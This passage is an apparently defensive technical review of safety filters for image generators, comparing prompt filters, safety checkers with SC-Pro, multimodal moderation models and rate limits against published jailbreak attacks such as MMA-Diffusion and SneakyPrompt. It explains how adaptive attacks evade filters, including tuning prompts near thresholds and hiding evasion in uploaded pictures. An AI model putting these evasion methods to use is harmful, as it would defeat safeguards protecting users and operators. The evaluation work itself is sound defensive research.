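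The table gives results on Stable Diffusion 1.5. For the middle column, Yang and colleagues set the filter to block 5% of harmless prompts. The last column is the share of harmless prompts the filter would have to block to catch 95% of the attack prompts. Ring-A-Bell and P4D are programs that search for prompts that still produce unsafe content on generators trained to suppress it.

| Attack prompts | Attacks that succeeded | False alarms needed to catch 95% |
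|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| P4D | 8.8% | 41.7% |
| SneakyPrompt | 9.9% | 6.5% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 10.2% | 6.6% |
| I2P, sexual (human-written) | 26.4% | 25.5% |

The five success rates average 11.7%. The paper's text gives 8.75%, the figure for P4D alone. The human-written prompts succeeded most often, probably because they read naturally, so translation changes them little and only the word check can catch them.

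Liu and colleagues found that NSFW-text-classifier stopped nearly all of MMA-Diffusion's prompts, but their comparison did not include harmless requests. In the GuardT2I tests, that classifier had to block 48.1% of harmless prompts to catch 95% of MMA-Diffusion's. To catch the same share, OpenAI's moderation tool had to block 40.2% of harmless prompts, and Detoxify 13.7%. Some of the protection a strict prompt filter appears to offer may simply come from how many prompts it refuses.

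GuardT2I takes about 0.06 seconds and can run while the generator makes the picture, which takes about 18 seconds. The main drawback for harmless users is the 5% false alarm rate, or one refusal in 20 requests. Yang and colleagues give an example of a false alarm in which the prompt named Malayalam, a major Indian language. They consider such errors less harmful because the generator draws rare terms badly anyway. But Malayalam speakers could be refused repeatedly.

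Unusually for this field, Yang and colleagues also gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter. They adapted MMA-Diffusion to evade GuardT2I. As they gave evasion more weight, the share of prompts that passed rose from 33% to 71%, but the share of those that still produced a harmful picture fell from 36% to 13%. The overall success rate stayed between 9% and 16%, but reached 24% when the attacker put in twice the effort. Evading the filter conflicts with producing a harmful picture because GuardT2I accepts a prompt only if it means roughly what it appears to mean.

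That test can't show how GuardT2I would combine with a safety checker. Yang and colleagues counted a picture as harmful when Stable Diffusion's checker flagged it, so the checker would have blocked every picture they counted as a success. Their count left out harmful pictures that the checker missed. They also compared their 24% with MMA-Diffusion's 85.48% success rate against the checker, but in that test the attacker altered an uploaded picture, which GuardT2I doesn't examine.

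DiffGuard, the classifier trained by El Khader and colleagues, comes in several versions that differ in size and in how they clean the text before classifying it. The table shows two of them.

| Test prompts | Medium: missed | Medium: false alarms | Large: missed | Large: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 1% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| SneakyPrompt | 20.1% | 0% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| *Unsafe Diffusion* prompts | 6.1% | 4.5% | 1.9% | 13.3% |

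The medium version caught nearly all of MMA-Diffusion's prompts but missed a fifth of SneakyPrompt's. False alarms varied just as much. The large version's false alarms more than tripled in the third test, which took its harmless prompts from real collections of captions and prompts; a language model had written the harmless prompts in the first two. Versions that skipped the text clean-up blocked about half of the harmless prompts in the first two tests, so a detail of how an operator installs the filter can matter more than its size.

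El Khader and colleagues did not test DiffGuard against an attacker who knew about it. The attack prompts predate the filter, so the low miss rates measure how well old attacks work against a new filter.

Two other prompt defences were tested against adapted attacks. *AEIOU* looks for signs of harm in the intermediate steps of the generator's text encoder because, it argues, the final embedding blends them with the rest of the sentence. It reports over 95% accuracy on every data set and resistance to adapted attacks. *SafeGuider* (2025) describes an adapted version of MMA-Diffusion whose prompts mostly lost their harmful meaning while evading the filter and produced only safe pictures. This agrees with the GuardT2I result and is encouraging for filters that work on meaning, though all three tests concern harm that the prompt itself expresses.

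### SC-Pro: does the verdict survive a small change?

An attack on a safety checker often moves the picture only just below the blocking threshold. *SC-Pro* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) exploits this in a defence that needs no training and works with an existing checker.

SC-Pro creates 15 slightly different variants of one of the request's inputs, which can be the starting noise, the prompt's embedding or the embedding of an uploaded picture. The generator makes a picture from the original input and from each variant, and the checker classifies all 16 pictures. SC-Pro blocks the request if too large a share of them looks unsafe. An ordinary picture of a beach should stay safe under small changes, but if an attacker has tuned a picture to score just below a threshold, some of its variants will probably score above it.

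Changing the inputs works better than changing the finished picture. Against SneakyPrompt, adding noise to the finished picture left a bypass rate of 37.0%, compared with 18.7% for SC-Pro, which changes the inputs. A small shift in the prompt's embedding can change what the picture shows, which random noise on the pixels doesn't do.

Park and colleagues tested text prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 200 prompts in each set. The table compares three checkers alone and with SC-Pro, using the random form of the changes. The first three rows show bypass rates, and the last shows the false alarm rate.

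| Prompts | Built-in checker | + SC-Pro | MHSC | + SC-Pro | Q16 | + SC-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 30.3% | 2.8% | 19.5% | 6.3% | 82.2% | 64.3% |
| SneakyPrompt | 67.3% | 18.7% | 63.0% | 38.7% | 72.7% | 53.2% |
| I2P (human-written) | 48.7% | 12.3% | 50.8% | 24.5% | 83.8% | 74.5% |
| Harmless prompts blocked | 1.3% | 11.3% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 8.5% | 14.0% |

Adding SC-Pro to the built-in checker stopped over 97% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts, but increased false alarms from about 1 in 75 harmless requests to 1 in 9. MHSC seems like the better tradeoff because it raised the false alarm rate by only 1.3 percentage points, though it also added less protection.

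Some of the improvement may come simply from SC-Pro being stricter. It also cut the bypass rate of human-written prompts, which nobody had tuned to sit near a threshold. Park and colleagues allowed up to 15% false alarms when they chose how many unsafe pictures should trigger a block. They don't report how the same checker would perform with lower thresholds and the same false alarm rate, which would be the fair comparison. The gain was smaller on SDXL, a model the attack prompts were not developed on, where MMA-Diffusion's bypass rate fell from 58% to 33%.

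The false alarm figures for text prompts are also open to doubt because it is unclear what the harmless prompts were. The appendix describes them as captions with an adult-content score above 0.99, the criterion Yang and colleagues used to choose harmful targets for MMA-Diffusion. That description is probably a mistake, since the built-in checker passed 98.7% of the resulting pictures.

### What SC-Pro did against altered uploads

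The editing test is more informative because it shows which input the attack depends on. Park and colleagues used MMA-Diffusion's 61 inpainting cases and 61 harmless edits of pictures of people. This table gives results for the second form of SC-Pro, which moves the chosen input around a circle instead of in random directions.

| Checker | Input that SC-Pro varied | Harmless edits blocked | Attacks that passed |
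|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | None (checker alone) | 2.2% | 79.2% |
| Built-in | Starting noise | 13.1% | 54.1% |
| Built-in | Prompt embedding | 13.1% | 60.7% |
| Built-in | Uploaded picture's embedding | 13.1% | 8.2% |
| MHSC | None (checker alone) | 1.6% | 26.2% |
| MHSC | Uploaded picture's embedding | 1.6% | 8.2% |

At the same false alarm rate, varying the upload stopped far more attacks than varying the prompt or the noise. The attacker had hidden the evasion in the uploaded picture, so a small change to the picture broke it. With MHSC, the improvement came with no measured rise in false alarms. However, the samples are small, so a measured false alarm rate of 1 in 61 is compatible with a true rate of almost 9%, and 5 successful attacks in 61 are compatible with a true bypass rate between about 3% and 18%.

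Q16 alone let through 68.9% of these attacks, but the original MMA-Diffusion study reported a single-image success rate of only 15.45% against it. Harmless pictures can't easily explain the gap, because the two studies' figures for the built-in checker and MHSC nearly match. This strengthens the suspicion that researchers set up Q16 differently.

Generating 16 pictures for every request is slow. Park and colleagues measured 65.3 seconds per request, and offer a faster version that makes the trial pictures with a simplified one-step generator, which takes 2.5 seconds. Against MMA-Diffusion, the faster version with the built-in checker still cut the bypass rate to 8.8%. On the human-written prompts it let through 54.8%, worse than the 48.7% for the checker without SC-Pro. An operator could avoid that by also running the ordinary check on the picture the user will receive. The faster version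 works only for text-to-image requests, because no suitable one-step editing model existed, so an editing service would have to use the slower version.

Park and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about SC-Pro and looked for prompts whose neighbours pass too. For text prompts based on SneakyPrompt, the bypass rate rose from 18.3% to 59.8%. They describe the defence as still effective, but this is generous because the attacker removed most of the protection SC-Pro gave against the original attack. SC-Pro did still help, since the same prompts got past the checker alone 93.1% of the time. The attack took seven days of computing for 200 prompts, or about 50 minutes each.

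In the editing test, the informed attacks got past SC-Pro in only 1.6% to 13.1% of cases. But one of the two seems to have been ineffective even without SC-Pro, since it succeeded against the checker alone in only 6.6% of cases, compared with 80.3% for the original attack. A more competent attacker might do much better, and no published test appears to have covered that case.

SC-Pro also can't help with subjects that the checker doesn't cover, because the neighbours of such a picture will pass as easily as the picture itself.

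### Making the two filters miss different attempts

An operator can reduce overlap by choosing checkers with different encoders and training data, though the evidence for this is mixed. MMA-Diffusion's altered pictures mostly failed against unfamiliar checkers. A vision-transformer classifier resisted Mirage much better than the built-in checker on one generator, but not on another. A different checker also has to be good at detecting unsafe images. Q16 learned different things from the built-in checker, but it let through 82.2% of MMA-Diffusion's text prompts in the SC-Pro tests, so it would probably add less than MHSC.

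Adding checkers can cause only a modest rise in false alarms. On the harmless edits in those tests, the built-in checker blocked 2.2%, MHSC 1.6% and Q16 0.5%, so running all three would block at most 4.4%. None of the image-pipeline studies measured how well such a set holds up against an attacker who knows every checker in it and targets them all at once.

When an uploaded picture carries the request, screening the picture restores the first layer of filtering. The screen can check for explicit content, writing or marks that contain an instruction, and tampering. The first two checks are ordinary classification tasks, and operators should expect them to block some legitimate edits, such as cropping a news photograph of a riot. Tampering is harder to detect because the changes are invisible. SC-Pro comes closest to a measured test for it, although it varies the upload's embedding and checks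 the results rather than examining the upload alone.

A single model that checks the prompt, the upload and the result together can catch harm that none of them shows alone. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) tested image systems by asking them to add a harmless element to a harmless picture, where the combination was harmful. When GPT-image-2, Qwen-Image and Step1x drew both elements, they prevented the harmful combination between 26.9% and 29.9% of the time.

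Several recent moderation models can take text and images together. *ProGuard* (2025) classifies a request and any response to it, and covers image generators as well as chatbots. It can also name a new category of harm when nothing on its list fits, which could help with subjects the written policy leaves out. *OmniGuard* (2025) extends the same approach to video and audio. It takes the operator's policy as part of its input and gives a written reason for each decision.

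Operators need to check what such a model receives. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate sound and video, includes two recent moderation models, Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard, that read only the text even when the request also has a picture. Three others from 2026, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Guard-3.5, SingGuard and Shieldstral, receive both the text and the picture.

A filter that reads pictures also gives attackers a new target. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes attacks that alter a harmless picture so that a joint text-and-image model flags it. Someone could spread such pictures online, and people who uploaded them in good faith would get a refusal. An ordinary false alarm rate wouldn't count these refusals, because it is measured on unaltered pictures.

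It is still unclear how much a joint model adds to an editing pipeline. Yang, Wu and colleagues, who tested how Gemini and GPT respond to unsafe uploads, note a lack of work on editing that considers both the input picture and the instruction and also measures the safety of the result. No published study appears to add a joint model to a prompt filter and a safety checker and then attack all three with full knowledge of them. Replacing both filters with a joint model would be risky, since one blind spot would then defeat the whole pipeline. Adding it to the two filters, which take less compute, keeps some independence between the checks but adds a third source of false alarms.

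### Limiting what repeated tries can teach

A rate limit reduces the number of attempts an attacker can make but leaves the joint miss rate unchanged. It has to be tight to stop an attack like Mirage, which needed only 8 to 9 queries on average for image targets.

A limit on refusals disrupts ordinary users less than a limit on requests, but only if false alarms are rare. Suppose a service suspends an account for the day after its third refusal. The table shows the chance that a harmless user who makes 50 requests would lose access, assuming false alarms are independent. The false alarm rates come from tests of real defences.

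| Defence | False alarm rate | Harmless users suspended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o pipeline, real-world scenarios | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| SC-Pro with MHSC, text prompts | 2.5% | 13% |
| GuardT2I | 5% | 46% |
| SC-Pro with the built-in checker, text prompts | 11.3% | 93% |

A service with a 5% false alarm rate therefore couldn't use this rule. In practice, false alarms would cluster on particular topics, so fewer people would lose access, but someone like a medical illustrator might lose it every day. An operator who wants a tight limit on retries should first get the false alarm rate well below 1%, even if the miss rate rises slightly.

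Refusals that don't name the filter prevent the attacker from beating the filters one at a time, but they conflict with advertised features of these defences. GuardT2I can stop generation early, which saves computing time but also lets the attacker infer that the prompt was the problem. The service could still stop early to save computing time but delay the refusal. *AEIOU* can show users which words triggered a block so that they can correct them, but that list would be just as useful to an attacker. An operator could reserve such explanations, including OmniGuard's written reasons, for its own reviewers and for users who appeal.

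Reviewing an account's attempts together can reveal a pattern that no single request shows, such as 15 rewordings of one refused request or a series of almost identical uploads. But honest users also reword requests after a false alarm, so after 8 or 9 attempts an attacker's requests may look much like a frustrated customer's. A reviewer could also look at requests that passed by a narrow margin, since an attacker near a threshold would produce more of them. OpenAI already suspends accounts that show a pattern of misuse, but no published test appears to measure how many attackers such reviews catch, how quickly they catch them, or how many harmless accounts are suspended.

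SC-Pro may also make it less useful to resubmit the same request. Enough of the 16 pictures have to pass at the same time, so one lucky draw of the starting noise should rarely succeed. Park and colleagues make a similar argument about the randomness in their method, but they did not test it by submitting the same request repeatedly.

### Suppressing harm inside the generator

A generator that avoids drawing harmful pictures acts as a third layer, but a fairly weak one on its own. In the GuardT2I tests, attacks succeeded on average 62% of the time against ESD, which uses retraining to remove a concept from a generator, and 65% to 72% of the time against two settings of SLD. The generator may also fail in some of the same cases as the filters, as OpenAI's results for thinking mode suggest.

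In *Disciplined Diffusion* (May 2026), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues propose returning a cleaned picture instead of a refusal. Their system compares the prompt's embedding with groups of harmful and harmless prompts, which should be harder to evade than a threshold for one concept. If the prompt looks harmful, the generator makes a provisional picture that the user doesn't see. The system then finds the parts that contribute most to the harmful meaning and blurs them before showing the user the picture.

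The procedure Zhang and colleagues describe edits a finished picture, although they present it as a change to the generating process. Their examples don't quite fit the procedure either, because the people in them end up fully clothed in a new composition, which blurring can't do. As described, the system is closer to a prompt filter joined to an automatic picture editor than to a generator that has learned to avoid harm.

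The tests covered only nudity, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. By NudeNet's count, the system removed 96.7% to 99.7% of the exposed body parts, compared with 71% to 75% for the built-in checker. However, the built-in checker still flagged 14% to 24% of the attempts as harmful after the clean-up, depending on the setting. The two measures count different things, and the checker may react to a blurred body as well as a visible one. The full system's removal rate on the same set of SneakyPrompt prompts also differs between tables, with 99.5% in one and 92.8% in another.

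Zhang and colleagues do not report the share of harmless prompts whose pictures the system would blur (the false alarm rate). On 25,000 ordinary captions, the pictures matched their captions almost as well with the system as without it (average CLIP scores of 24.45 and 24.56), but these averages could hide serious damage to a small share of pictures. They tested the system on attack prompts that earlier researchers had released and did not test an attacker who knew of the system. A determined attacker might learn from the blur, which shows where the system found a problem.

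Their tests show, though they don't point it out, that combining defences can work less well than using one alone. Adding the system to ESD raised the removal rate from 84.2% to 95.8%, and adding it to the strongest setting of SLD raised it from 81.8% to 98.2%, but the system alone had removed 99.5%. Unlike a filter that can only block, a layer that changes the picture can let more harm through, perhaps because it alters the content that the next layer was looking for. An operator can find out whether a combination does worse only by testing the layers together.
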